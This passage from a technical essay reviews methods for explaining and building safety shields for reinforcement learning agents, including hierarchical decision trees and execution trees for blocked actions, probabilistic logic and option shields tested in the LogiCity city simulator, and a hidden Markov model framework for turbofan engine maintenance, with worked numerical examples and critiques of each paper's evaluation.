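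This approach works because many policies perform almost equally well and the designer can choose a simple one, but someone explaining an existing shield has to describe that shield. The small trees also have only one action per leaf, and if that action is unavailable in some state, the agent picks an available one at random. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that information about available actions usually exists elsewhere, for instance in a shield. Their trees are small partly because they omit this information, which a tree for a shield has to contain.

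Some methods do keep the sets of allowed actions. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen et al., 2025) computes shields for systems with continuous quantities such as speed and height. It divides the state space into a grid, then merges neighbouring cells that allow the same actions into larger boxes. The resulting tree is smaller than the grid and allows exactly the same actions.

An exact tree can still mislead a reader about why a rule exists. In one of their examples, a player has to keep a ball bouncing, and one version of the shield forbids hitting the ball when it moves too fast. A fast ball is in no danger of stopping. The rule exists because the computation covers only a limited range of speeds and heights, and this version treats leaving that range as unsafe. A reader who sees only the tree would probably look for a physical danger.

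In *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams*, Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues (2025) reduce repetition in decision trees by storing each repeated subtree once and pointing to it from every place it occurs. In half of their cases, the resulting diagrams were no larger than ordinary trees. They argue that the smallest explanation is best and compare merging subtrees to removing duplicated code from a program. This is plausible, but they measured only size, and following pointers also takes readers effort.

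### Four kinds of state

Rieder and colleagues keep every allowed action but divide the explanation into parts. They start from the risk of each action, computed by model checking as in the Pac-Man shield, and compare it with a threshold $\varepsilon$ that the user chooses. This gives four categories of state:

- In a safe state, every action has a risk of at most $\varepsilon$.
- In a critical state, some actions have a risk of at most $\varepsilon$ and others exceed it.
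- In a dangerous state, every action exceeds $\varepsilon$, but no violation has occurred yet.
- In an unsafe state, the violation has already occurred.

In a safe state, the shield allows every action. In a critical state, it allows only actions whose risk is within the threshold. In a dangerous state it allows the least risky action, and in an unsafe state it allows none. The threshold is absolute because it applies to each action's own risk. The rules that Heck and colleagues call multiplicative and additive $\delta$-shields are relative because they compare an action's risk with that of the safest action available.

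Each time the car on the wet road tries to brake, it fails with probability 0.1. The table shows how the categories apply to this car at speed three with $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

| Distance in cells | Risk of braking | Risk of holding | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.037 | Safe |
| 9 | 0.013 | 0.118 | Critical |
| 7 | 0.037 | 0.271 | Critical |
| 6 | 0.118 | 1 | Dangerous |

At six cells, the shield allows braking although its risk is more than twice the threshold. An allowed action is therefore not always safe, and a reader needs the category to tell whether it is. The categories also depend on $\varepsilon$, so if the user raised it to 0.15, the state at nine cells would become safe and the state at six cells would become critical.

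### One blocked action at three levels

Rieder and colleagues illustrate their explanations with a car at position 3 and an object at position 7. The shield has blocked the car from keeping its current speed, and a human operator wants to know why.

The level-one tree, which the designers compute in advance, sorts all states into the four categories. In the example, the distance is 4 metres, so the tree classifies the state as critical, as it does all states with a distance between 3 and 10 metres. The operator learns that the car is close enough for some actions to be too risky, but not yet which ones.

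The level-two tree covers only the states in that leaf of the level-one tree, and its leaves contain sets of allowed actions. It allows only braking when the object is less than 5 metres away, but would also allow the car to keep its speed at greater distances. The operator can see which action is available and how much further away the object would have to be for the car to keep its speed. For a dangerous leaf, the level-two tree gives the least risky action instead. Safe and unsafe leaves need no level-two tree because the shield allows every action in safe leaves and none in unsafe ones.

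At level three, an execution tree shows what could happen after the blocked action. If the car keeps its speed, it moves to position 5. From there, it collides within two steps even if it brakes.

To build an execution tree, the algorithm assumes that the agent takes the blocked action once and the safest available action at every later step. No choices remain, so every path has a definite probability. The algorithm lists the paths that end in a violation, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches the threshold. It then merges paths that begin the same way to form the tree.

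Finding the most probable paths is a shortest-path problem in disguise. A path $\tau$ whose steps have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ satisfies

$$\Pr(\tau) = \prod_i p_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\log \Pr(\tau) = \sum_i (-\log p_i)$$

If each step has length $-\log p_i$, the shortest path is the most probable one, and standard algorithms can list the next shortest paths in order.

The car's movements in this example are certain, so one path is enough. On the wet road, several paths lead to a crash. Suppose the car holds its speed of three at seven cells, which brings it to four cells. It then crashes if its first attempt to brake fails (probability 0.1), if the first works and the second fails (0.09), or if only the third fails (0.081). These probabilities add up to the 0.271 found earlier. With a threshold of 0.05, the algorithm stops after the first of these paths, and the execution tree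 shows a crash probability of 0.1.

The probability in an execution tree is thus a lower bound on the risk. It is large enough to justify the block, but a reader who took it as the risk of the action would underestimate that risk, in this case by almost two thirds. The tree would contain all three crashes only if the threshold were above 0.19. When the threshold is zero, a single path is enough to justify the block, however improbable.

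As with the Pac-Man shield, the agent's actual chance of a violation could be higher still, because nothing makes it take the safest action at every later step.

### Frozen lakes, highways and taxiways

Rieder and colleagues tested the method in three simulated environments. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a grid of ice with holes, and each move has a 0.05 probability of sending it in an unintended direction. The risk threshold is 0.075, and the shield's lookahead is unlimited. The trees can use the agent's coordinates, its distance to the nearest hole and its distance to a hole in each of the four directions.

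For one such grid, the level-two tree for dangerous states has the agent move east if the nearest hole in that direction is far enough away, and otherwise move towards the nearest safe state. An execution tree shows why the agent is not allowed to move north from position (6,7). The tree's paths have a combined probability of 0.08 of ending in a hole, just above the threshold. Because the algorithm stops at the threshold, the full risk of the move may be higher.

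They also generated grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50, with ten random examples of each size and holes in about 15% of the cells. The trees were several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield's table. With holes in about 4% of the cells, the trees stayed small even on very large grids. With 20%, they grew, because a cell surrounded by several holes is often dangerous rather than critical, which makes the two categories harder to separate. Tree size therefore depends on how close together the hazards are as well as on the number of states.

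In the highway environment, the agent must keep a distance of 20 metres from other cars. The road has two or three lanes, and the agent's speed is either fixed or variable. In the taxiing environment, the agent steers an aircraft along a centreline. Its heading may be off by at most 20 degrees, and it must stay close to the line. The main text gives the limit as 0.8 metres, but the appendix gives it as 80 decimetres, or 8 metres. Steering is predictable in one version, while in the other the aircraft sometimes turns further than intended. Both environments use a threshold of zero, so the shield treats an action with any risk as unsafe.

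In the table, the shield's size is the size of its lookup table, and a tree's size is its number of nodes. The last column gives the combined size of the level-one tree and an average level-two tree, which is roughly what a person would see when asking about one critical state.

| Scenario | Shield table | Single tree | Level one | Level two (average) | Both levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
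| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 | 42 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 | 19.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 | 102.1 |
| Taxiing, first model | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 | 27 |
| Taxiing, second model | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 | 38 |

The appendix gives different figures for three lanes with variable speed, with slightly under 70 nodes at level one and an average of 36 at level two, but the sum is about the same.

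### How much the hierarchy saves

The abstract's claim that the trees are "several orders of magnitude smaller than the original shield" holds for the largest highway scenario. In the smaller scenarios, the level-one tree is about 30 to 500 times smaller than the table.

Most of this reduction comes from replacing the table with a tree. With three lanes and variable speed, a single tree is about 400 times smaller than the table, and dividing the tree into levels reduces what the user reads by about another factor of five. In three of the six scenarios, the two levels together are slightly larger than the single tree. Rieder and colleagues write that the hierarchy is more compact in most cases, which is true if each level is compared separately with the single tree.

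Each critical or dangerous leaf also has a level-two tree, but the table gives only the average size of these trees. For two lanes with variable speed, the appendix contains enough detail to work out the total. The level-one tree has nine nodes, five of which are leaves. Its description implies that at least one leaf is safe and at least one is unsafe, so at most three need a level-two tree. One level-two tree has 81 nodes, so the average can be 33 only if there are three. Together, the three have about 99 nodes, and adding the level-one tree brings the total to about 108, close to the single tree's 113.

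A similar calculation for three lanes is less certain because the paper does not report how many leaves of the level-one tree need a level-two tree. The level-one tree has 57 nodes, 29 of which are leaves. If 12 or more of those leaves need a level-two tree of average size, the whole hierarchy is larger than the single tree of 555 nodes.

So the hierarchy mainly reduces what a person reads at one time. Rieder and colleagues present it as an alternative to showing the user everything at once, and it helps an operator with a question about one state. Some level-two trees are larger than the average, though, and an operator whose state falls in one particular leaf of the two-lane tree gets the tree with 81 nodes. An inspector who has to approve the whole shield before use gains much less, because they must read all the level-two trees.

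Node counts may also exaggerate how hard the single tree is to use. To find the allowed actions in one state, a person follows only one path through the tree. No path would have more than nine questions if the 555-node tree were perfectly balanced, but some could be far longer if it were badly unbalanced. Andriushchenko and colleagues use the longest path as their main limit on a tree's size, and reporting it here would have made the comparison more informative.

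The method computes level-two trees on request, taking about one to four seconds on average in the highway scenarios. At 20 metres per second, the car travels more than 20 metres in that time, so a passenger would receive the explanation after the situation had passed. Designers could avoid the delay by computing these trees in advance, since each depends only on a leaf of the level-one tree. Execution trees, however, depend on the exact state and action. Rieder and colleagues show one example but report no sizes, so it is unclear how large these trees become when a violation can happen in many improbable ways.

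### Questions supplied by experts

The trees are small partly because experts write some of the questions. The basic questions compare one feature of the state with a number, such as "is the speed at least 25?" In the highway environment, the designers added quantities of their own. One of them measures how much room remains if the car accelerates behind another vehicle in its lane:

$$rd_A = d_1 - (v_e + \Delta_v - v_1) - 20$$

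Here $d_1$ is the distance to the other vehicle, $v_e$ and $v_1$ are the speeds of the agent's car and the other vehicle, $\Delta_v$ is the increase in speed and 20 is the safety distance. If the other vehicle is 30 metres ahead and moving at a speed of 20, and the agent's car accelerates from 26 to 27, the remaining room is $30 - 7 - 20 = 3$ metres.

A single test of $rd_A$ can now replace many tests of distance and speed in the tree. But the designers have moved some of the reasoning from the tree into the definition of $rd_A$. A reader who doesn't know that definition will understand little from a node that uses it, and the node count doesn't include the effort of learning it.

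Good questions also help the tree explain why a cell is dangerous. In Frozen Lake, a tree could classify every cell correctly by its coordinates alone, but "column 6, row 7 is critical" does not give a reason, whereas "a hole is one step to the north" does. Trees using either kind of question would match the shield perfectly. The learning algorithm chooses questions by how well they separate the categories, regardless of whether they concern the cause of the danger. Whether a path through the tree reads as a reason therefore depends largely on which questions the experts list.

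Rieder and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. They attribute the large trees for three lanes with variable speed to special cases, such as a car that can move to the rightmost lane and brake before it reaches the vehicle in front. They report that a question written for these cases would drastically reduce the tree but require more detailed knowledge of the domain. They leave generating such questions automatically to future work. Until then, the method will probably work best where people understand the hazards well enough to describe them.

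### The shield, the model and the policy

The level-one and level-two trees match the shield in every state, so they represent it faithfully but also reproduce any mistakes in it. When Rieder and colleagues trained agents behind their shields, the agent on the three-lane road with variable speed crashed a few times. They attribute the crashes to an inexact model of the environment and stress the need for accurate models. An operator who consulted the trees just before such a crash could have found the action that led to it listed as allowed, with a clear but incorrect reason.

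Readable trees can also make such mistakes easier to find, as the bug in the cruise-control model shows. Experts who knew the equations of motion found that bug, but a passenger would be less likely to notice it.

It is still unknown how well readers understand these trees. Rieder and colleagues measured explainability by tree size and involved no human participants. They propose, as future work, a user study and the use of generative AI to put the explanations into words for non-specialists. The test suggested for the car example, in which participants name the allowed actions, could directly compare the hierarchy with the single tree. The two-lane road with variable speed would suit this comparison well because both versions have about the same total number of nodes.

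Like the table in the car example, the trees do not explain why the agent picks one allowed action over another. Rieder and colleagues chose this limit deliberately. Other researchers train trees to imitate an agent's whole policy, whereas this method uses them only to explain the safety restrictions. The neural network still makes the decisions, so the agent keeps its performance.

Rieder and colleagues plan to focus future explanations on the states that a trained policy visits most often. This would make the trees more relevant to the agent's behaviour, but if a car changed lanes on an empty highway, the passenger would still learn only that the shield allowed it.

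## Safety rules for whole manoeuvres: simulated city driving

The shields in the earlier cases need a model of how the environment moves from one state to the next. Such a model is hard to write for a car in a city, but people can often state in a few rules what is dangerous. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, Yang, Marra and colleagues build a shield from such rules and uncertain sensor readings. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues extend the method from single actions to whole manoeuvres and test it in a simulated city.

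### Rules that turn sensor readings into probabilities

A probabilistic logic shield is a short program in ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts can be uncertain. The program contains the policy's probability for each action, facts about the surroundings and the rules that define safety.

In the driving example of Yang and colleagues, a neural network uses the car's sensor data to estimate the probability of an obstacle in front of the car (0.8), to its left (0.2) and to its right (0.5). The example has one rule that accelerating with an obstacle in front causes a crash with probability 0.9, and another that the car is safe if it does not crash. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability $1 - 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.28$.

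The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$\pi^{+}(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} P(\text{safe} \mid s,a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)}$$

The table applies this formula to the example policy. The calculation assumes that steering towards an obstacle always causes a crash and that braking or doing nothing never does.

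| Action | Policy | Probability of safety | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Steer right | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 1 | 0.19 |
| Brake | 0.10 | 1 | 0.19 |
| Steer left | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Reweighting lowers the probability of a crash from 48% to 32%. But accelerating is still the most likely action, even though it would cause a crash 72% of the time.

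Yang and colleagues prove that reweighting never makes a policy less safe by the program's own measure. If $X$ is the safety of an action drawn from the original policy, the policy's safety is the average of $X$. The shielded policy's safety is the average of $X^2$ divided by the average of $X$, which is at least as large. Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, stress that this guarantee holds on average and does not make each step safe. The shield forces a particular action only if every other action has zero probability of being safe under the program.

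Because dangerous actions remain possible, training could still reward them. Yang and colleagues therefore add a penalty that grows as the shielded policy becomes less safe. They also train the network through the shield, so it learns preferences that give good results after the shield reweights them. These preferences alone do not describe how the car behaves.

### What a reader can check

The shield for a car-racing game is short enough to check line by line. The car should stay off the grass, and its sensors detect grass in front, on the left and on the right. One rule marks steering left or accelerating as unsafe if there is grass only on the left, and a second rule does the same for the right.

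A reader can find gaps in these rules without running the program. No rule uses the front sensor. If there is grass on both sides, every action counts as safe. The rules also leave out speed, so the same actions count as safe for a slow car and a fast one.

The missing speed information affected the results. Yang and colleagues compared their method with an unshielded agent and with a hard shield that used the same sensors and rules but rejected unsafe actions. With perfect sensors on the smoother of two tracks, the normalised number of violations was 0.60 without a shield, 0.84 with the hard shield and 0.21 with their method, so the readable rules helped only when the agent could partly depart from them. Yang and colleagues explain that the sensors do not capture the car's inertia, so an agent has to act slightly unsafely to learn how the car behaves.

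The facts are harder to check than the rules. A person can read that the probability of an obstacle in front is 0.8, but the number comes from a neural network without an explanation. In the experiments, these networks were more than 99% accurate on test images.

A safety score also has no meaning apart from its rules. Chatterji and Acar call any behaviour the designer wants "safe", including cooperation. In one of their games, two agents can harvest plants alone or hunt a stag together. Weak rules required cooperation only when both agents were near a stag, and strong rules required it more generally. The agents' average safety scores were almost the same, 0.96 and 0.95, but they caught about 13 stags per episode under the weak rules and 77 under the strong ones.

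### From one step to a whole option

Rules about the next step can miss a danger that develops over several steps. Ascari and colleagues give the example of a car accelerating towards a green traffic light. This may be safe at that moment but leave too little room to stop when the light turns red.

Designers can write rules that look further ahead, but the number of sensors and the computing time rise quickly. Yang and colleagues tested this in a version of Pac-Man. Looking one step ahead required 4 sensors and 0.01 seconds per evaluation, while looking three steps ahead required 24 sensors and 0.66 seconds. The normalised number of violations fell from 0.82 with one step to 0.57 with three. Looking four steps ahead required 40 sensors and more than 27 seconds per evaluation, and Yang and colleagues reported no violation figure for it. A longer program also contains more assumptions for a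 reader to check. For example, the two-step version assumes that the agent does nothing on its second step and that ghosts can move to any neighbouring cell.

Ascari and colleagues keep the one-step rules and estimate the safety of an entire option, a behaviour that lasts several steps. They define it as the expected product of the safety of its steps:

$$P(\text{safe} \mid s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} P(\text{safe} \mid s_t,a_t)\right]$$

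Here $T$ is the number of steps option $o$ lasts, and the average is taken over all the ways the option could unfold from state $s$. If an option always takes the same three steps, with safeties of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90, its safety is $0.99 \times 0.95 \times 0.90$, or about 0.85.

Multiplying the steps' safety probabilities is correct only if, once the path is known, whether one step is safe is independent of whether the others are. Suppose an option crosses five cells in one zone, and there is a 10% chance that the zone is forbidden. The five cells are either all allowed or all forbidden, so the option is safe with probability 0.9, but the product is $0.9^5$, or about 0.59. The problem does not arise in the city experiments, where the sensors make no errors.

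The definition also covers only the time until the option ends. In the example of the car and the fallen tree, suppose "cruise" holds a speed of three and ends three cells from the tree. No collision happens while the option runs, so its safety is 1, but the car can no longer stop before it hits the tree. The risks that Jansen and colleagues compute for Pac-Man would include such a collision if it fell within the horizon they use.

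### Learning the safety of an option

To compute the expected product directly, the designers would need the probability of every path. Ascari and colleagues avoid this with a recursive form. After each step, the option either ends or continues from the next state:

$$P(\text{safe} \mid s,o) = \mathbb{E}\Big[P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)\big(\beta(s') + (1-\beta(s'))\,P(\text{safe} \mid s',o)\big)\Big]$$

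where $\beta(s')$ is the probability that the option ends on reaching $s'$. If it ends, only the safety of the current step counts. If it continues, the safety of the remaining steps multiplies it.

They prove that this equation has exactly one solution if the option always ends within some fixed number of steps $N$. Applying the equation repeatedly to any initial guess between 0 and 1 gives the solution in at most $N$ rounds. After $k$ rounds, the results from two different guesses can differ only to the extent that the option may still be running after $k$ steps. The option has ended after $N$ steps, so by then the initial guess no longer affects the result.

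In the three-step option, for example, if the initial guess is 0.5 for every state, the first round gives the correct value of 0.90 for the last step. The second round gives $0.95 \times 0.90 = 0.855$ from the middle step onwards, and the third gives 0.85 for the whole option.

These rounds still require the transition probabilities. In practice, a safety critic learns the values from experience, without a transition model. After each observed step, it calculates a target from the safety of that step and its current estimate for the next state, then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the target:

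$$y_t = P(\text{safe} \mid s_t,a_t)\big[\beta(s_{t+1}) + (1-\beta(s_{t+1}))\,\hat P(\text{safe} \mid s_{t+1},o)\big]$$

$$\hat P_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\hat P_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,y_t$$

Here $\hat P_{\text{old}}$ and $\hat P_{\text{new}}$ are the critic's estimates for the current state and option before and after the update.

Suppose the critic's estimate for the current state is 0.60, the step has a safety of 0.95, and the option continues to a state with an estimate of 0.80. The target is $0.95 \times 0.80 = 0.76$. With a step size $\alpha$ of 0.1, the new estimate is 0.616.

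The critic can learn before the policy, from steps collected in advance, or online while the policy learns. The rules already give the safety of each step, so the critic needs no extra logical inference.

### Reweighting and blocking

The shield uses the critic's estimate for each option to reweight the high-level policy, with the same formula that Yang and colleagues use for actions. For example, if the policy chooses between two options with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and their safeties are 0.5 and 0.95, multiplying gives 0.40 and 0.19, which rescale to about 0.68 and 0.32. The safer option is now more likely, but the agent will still choose the other, which has an even chance of a violation, about twice as often.

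The policy favoured the riskier option by 4 to 1 and the safety estimates favoured the other by 1.9 to 1, so combining the two left the riskier option ahead by about 2.1 to 1. The executed option alone does not show whether the shield had any effect, but a log that records both factors lets a reader separate the policy's preference from the shield's influence.

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) also uses a learned safety critic, but forbids any action whose estimated probability of leading to a later failure exceeds a threshold. A 10% threshold would block the first option in the example and leave only the second. The explanation is then shorter: the first option's estimated risk exceeded the threshold.

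Errors in the critic affect the two rules differently. Reweighting depends only on the ratios between estimates, so safety estimates of 0.10 and 0.19 give the same result as 0.50 and 0.95. An error that scales all the estimates by the same factor therefore has no effect. But the shield also changes nothing when every option is equally dangerous, so comparing the probabilities before and after shielding would not reveal the danger. The ratio rule of Jansen and colleagues has a similar weakness.

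How well a threshold works depends on the accuracy of the estimates it is applied to. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) contrasts reward estimates, which only need to rank actions correctly, with cost estimates, which can lead to an unsafe policy if they are too low. It proposes training several critics and using a cautious upper estimate of the cost. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) similarly gives more weight to the most pessimistic of several predictions. The critic of Ascari and colleagues makes a single estimate without such a correction.

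Reweighting also lacks both properties that Heck and colleagues require of an ideal shield. It does not keep the risk below a chosen limit, and it can alter a policy that already meets the limit, because it favours safer options even when riskier ones are acceptable. However, the calculation is simple and the policy can learn through it.

### The LogiCity experiments

Ascari and colleagues tested their method in LogiCity, a grid-based city simulator. *LogiCity* (2024) introduced the original tasks, in which a car follows a set route of more than 40 steps and chooses to go slowly, normally or fast, or to stop. The car has to learn rules that the designers do not give it, such as stopping near an ambulance. Other road users react to the car, and the mix of road users changes between training and testing.

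The option-shielding experiments use a much simpler task. The agent has to get from a fixed starting cell to a fixed goal, and it can move left, right, up or down, or stop. It receives the safety rules and observes only its coordinates and whether it is school time. Half of the episodes take place during school time, when pedestrians occupy cells on the shortest route. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, breaks a rule or runs out of steps. The task is closer to finding a route around fixed hazards than to driving in traffic.

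There are two maps. The Large Map has 43 × 43 cells, eight pedestrians and a military zone that the agent must never enter, so the safe route includes a long detour. The Stochastic Map has 23 × 23 cells, three pedestrians and simulated inertia, which means that at each step the agent repeats its previous move with probability 0.3, regardless of the move it has chosen.

The designers defined four options by hand, one for each direction. Each takes the agent to the next intersection in that direction. All the agents learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard model-free training method. Ascari and colleagues compared the shielded agents with five others:

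- PPO choosing single actions, without a shield
- PPO choosing single actions, with the one-step shield of Yang and colleagues
- PPO choosing options, without a shield
- PPO choosing options, with a penalty in the reward for each violation
- PPO choosing options, with a Lagrangian method, which adjusts the weight of the violations during training to keep them below a limit

Each agent was trained in ten runs of 500,000 steps, each with a different random seed. The table shows how much option shielding reduced total violations during training.

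| Map | Compared with | Pretrained critic | Online critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Options, no shield | Almost no violations | 87% fewer |
| Large | Options, Lagrangian | Almost no violations | 83% fewer |
| Stochastic | Options, Lagrangian | 99% fewer | 80% fewer |
| Stochastic | Options, reward penalty | 99% fewer | 79% fewer |
| Stochastic | Single actions, one-step shield | 98% fewer | 75% fewer |

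For the Large Map, the table includes only the baselines that consistently reached the goal. The others had few violations but did not solve the task, and the two agents that chose single actions never learned to reach the goal. On the Stochastic Map, every method learned an optimal or nearly optimal route, but the one-step shield without options and the options without a shield both had several times as many violations as option shielding, which suggests that the combination matters.

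The percentages don't show how much the number of violations differed between the maps. In the tuning runs, which used three seeds, the chosen Lagrangian agent committed about 773 violations on the Large Map and 77 on the Stochastic Map. If the main runs were similar, the online critic still allowed roughly 130 and 15. The reward-penalty baseline may also have been weaker than it needed to be. On the Large Map, the agent failed to reach the goal with any of the six penalties tried, the smallest of which was already a tenth of the reward for success.

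The pretrained critic looks almost perfect, but it learns from steps collected earlier, and the near-zero counts seem to cover only the training after that. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that learning to be safe requires visiting unsafe states, and they pretrain their own critic where failures are tolerable. The results for the online critic are more relevant to a vehicle that has no simulator to practise in.

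Ascari and colleagues criticise Srinivasan and colleagues' method for assuming that every violation ends the episode, since a car that bumps into another can usually continue. Ascari and colleagues' own definition does not need this assumption. But their experiments end the episode at a violation, so the results do not show how their method performs when the agent continues after one.

### Inertia that the rules leave out

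The rules for LogiCity are even shorter than those for the racing game. An action is unsafe if it takes the agent into a cell with a pedestrian or into the military zone, and stopping is always safe. A resident or a traffic planner could probably check whether these rules prohibit the right actions.

On the Stochastic Map, however, the rules leave out inertia. Suppose the agent has just moved up, a pedestrian is in the next cell up, and the agent now chooses to stop. According to the rules, stopping is safe with probability 1. But the agent has a 0.3 probability of moving up again and hitting the pedestrian, so the true probability that stopping is safe is 0.7. Someone who read only the rules would be misled, and a one-step shield has the same error.

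The critic learns from observed steps, so it can partly correct for what the rules omit. This advantage over a shield computed entirely from a faulty model probably explains much of the improvement on this map.

The correction is limited because the effect of inertia depends on the agent's previous move, which the critic does not receive as input. The critic therefore gives the same estimate for choosing "left" at a given intersection whether the agent arrived moving up or left. Arriving moving up is more dangerous if there are pedestrians just above the intersection, so the estimate is an average that depends on how the agent usually arrived during training. The state would have to include the last move for an option's safety to be independent of the high-level policy, as Ascari and colleagues state it is.

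### A map of risk without a path

People can interpret more of this system than of an ordinary learned agent. The designers defined the options instead of having the agent learn them, and each has a plain meaning, such as "go right to the next intersection". Ascari and colleagues also draw the critic as a map, colouring each cell by the estimated safety of starting a given option there. During school time on the Stochastic Map, "up" is dark in the middle of the road that leads to the pedestrians, while "left" is bright everywhere.

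Eight such maps, two for each option (one with school time and one without), show everything the critic has learned about a city. This is possible because the agent observes only three variables. If the critic also used speed and the positions of other cars, a reader could see only the slices that someone chose to plot.

Ascari and colleagues conclude from the maps that the critic is accurate, since the dark areas lie where the known hazards are. This is reasonable evidence that the critic has found the main dangers, but it does not measure fidelity. These grids are small enough to compute the exact safety of every option from the simulator's transition probabilities. Comparing those values with the critic's estimates would reveal the largest error and whether it occurred at an intersection where it mattered.

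The maps do not distinguish a known risk from missing data. In one version, the critic is a table whose entries all start at 0.5. An entry still at 0.5 after training could mean that the chance of a violation is even, or that the agent never tried that option there. A count of visits beside each estimate would separate the two cases.

More seriously, the critic does not show why an action is dangerous. Rieder and colleagues can justify a blocked action by listing paths that lead to a violation, because they have the transition probabilities. The critic reduces all the possible paths to one number. If "down" has an estimated safety of 0.1, a reader cannot tell whether the danger is a pedestrian two cells away or the military zone at the far end. Designers could search the stored training steps for an actual violation and show it as an example. But the example would not show how likely that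 path was, and the stored steps might contain none for a state that the agent rarely visited.

The one-step rules can still explain a violation afterwards by identifying which prohibition the agent broke and at which step. But before the option begins, when a passenger might want to object, the critic's estimate is the only reason available.

As with the earlier shields, the rules and maps do not explain how the policy network chooses between equally safe options. Ascari and colleagues measured violations and return, but not whether people understood the agent. If they showed participants the maps and asked which way the agent would go, the correct answer would often depend on the network's preferences, which the maps leave out. It would be fairer to ask which options the shield makes less likely, though participants would still have to compare four maps at the same cell to answer.

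## A hidden Markov model above a learning agent: turbofan engines

The designers of the city simulator could write rules about pedestrians and a military zone because those hazards are marked on the map. A maintenance crew can't see the wear inside a running jet engine, so it has to infer the wear from readings of temperature, pressure and flow. Abbas, Chasparis and Kelleher proposed a two-level agent for this problem, the Specialized Reinforcement Learning Agent (SRLA), in *Interpretable Hidden Markov Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Hierarchical Framework for Predictive Maintenance* (2022). The upper level is a statistical model that estimates the engine's condition, and the lower level is a neural network that decides when to replace the engine. They also published a conference version, *Interpretable Input-Output Hidden Markov Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Predictive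 Maintenance* (2022), and extended the work in 2023.

The engines are turbofans from C-MAPSS, a NASA simulator. A turbofan has a large fan at the front. Some of the air from the fan passes through the engine's core, where a high-pressure compressor squeezes it before combustion, and the rest flows around the core. Each simulated engine starts with some wear and runs until it fails. The data contain sensor readings for every flight, or cycle. Abbas and colleagues used four datasets.

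| Dataset | Operating conditions | Kinds of fault | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 1 | 1 | Choosing settings |
| FD002 | 6 | 1 | Comparing systems |
| FD003 | 1 | 2 | Matching hidden states to faults |
| DS01 | Not specified | 1 | Matching hidden states to stages of wear |

At each cycle, the agent either holds, so the engine keeps flying, or replaces the engine. Abbas and colleagues left out repair because they had no data on it.

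### Inferring wear from sensor readings

A hidden Markov model (HMM) describes a system whose state nobody observes directly. It consists of the probabilities of starting in each hidden state, of moving from one state to another, and of each sensor reading in each state. A training algorithm estimates these probabilities from the readings, without anyone labelling the states.

Suppose an engine is either healthy or worn. A healthy engine becomes worn with probability 0.05 per cycle, and a worn engine never recovers. One sensor reads "hot" with probability 0.1 if the engine is healthy and 0.7 if it is worn. If a healthy engine then gives a hot reading, the probability that it has become worn is

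$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.7}{0.05 \times 0.7 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 0.27$$

A second hot reading raises this to 0.76 and a third to 0.96. In general, the model computes the probability of each hidden state $S_i$ at cycle $t$ from the readings $Y$ and its learned parameters $\lambda$:

$$\gamma_t(i) = P(x_t = S_i \mid Y, \lambda)$$

Picking the most probable state separately at each cycle can produce an impossible history. After two hot readings and two normal ones, the example engine would pass from healthy to worn and back to healthy. Abbas and colleagues therefore used the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most probable sequence as a whole. In the example, it classifies the engine as healthy throughout and the hot readings as chance variation.

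A plain HMM does not account for how the engine is being flown. If healthy engines often run hot at full throttle, a hot reading at full throttle is only weak evidence of wear. An input-output hidden Markov model (IOHMM) lets the transition and reading probabilities depend on operating conditions such as throttle. If the probability of a hot reading at full throttle is 0.6 for a healthy engine and 0.9 for a worn one, the probability of wear after a single hot reading is only about 0.07.

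### When the network takes over

Abbas and colleagues found that the hidden states track an engine's health but are too coarse to pick out the last cycle before failure, which is the cheapest time to replace it. SRLA therefore uses the IOHMM only to detect that failure is near. The agent holds unless the engine is in a near-failure state. In that state, the network reads the raw sensor data and operating conditions and chooses whether to hold or replace the engine. The network trains only on these late cycles, so it does not have to learn from the many uneventful flights on which holding is obviously right.

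The reward penalizes both early replacement and failure. Holding costs nothing while the engine works. Replacing it at cycle $t$ costs $c_r/t$, and letting it fail at its final cycle $T$ costs $(c_r + c_f)/T$, where $c_r$ is the cost of a replacement and $c_f$ the additional cost of a failure. Abbas and colleagues set $c_r$ to 100 and $c_f$ to 1,000. With these values, an engine that would fail at cycle 200 costs 1.0 if the agent replaces it at cycle 100, about 0.50 if the agent replaces it at cycle 199, and 5.5 if it fails.

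Because of this division, the upper level explains some of the agent's decisions but not others. The hidden state fully explains why the agent did not replace an engine early in its life, because the agent always holds in that state. But if a mechanic asks why the agent replaced the engine on this flight instead of the next, the state shows only that the network was active. The networks in the experiments had between 37,000 and 468,000 parameters, and a reader still cannot tell why they chose a particular cycle.

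### From state numbers to faults

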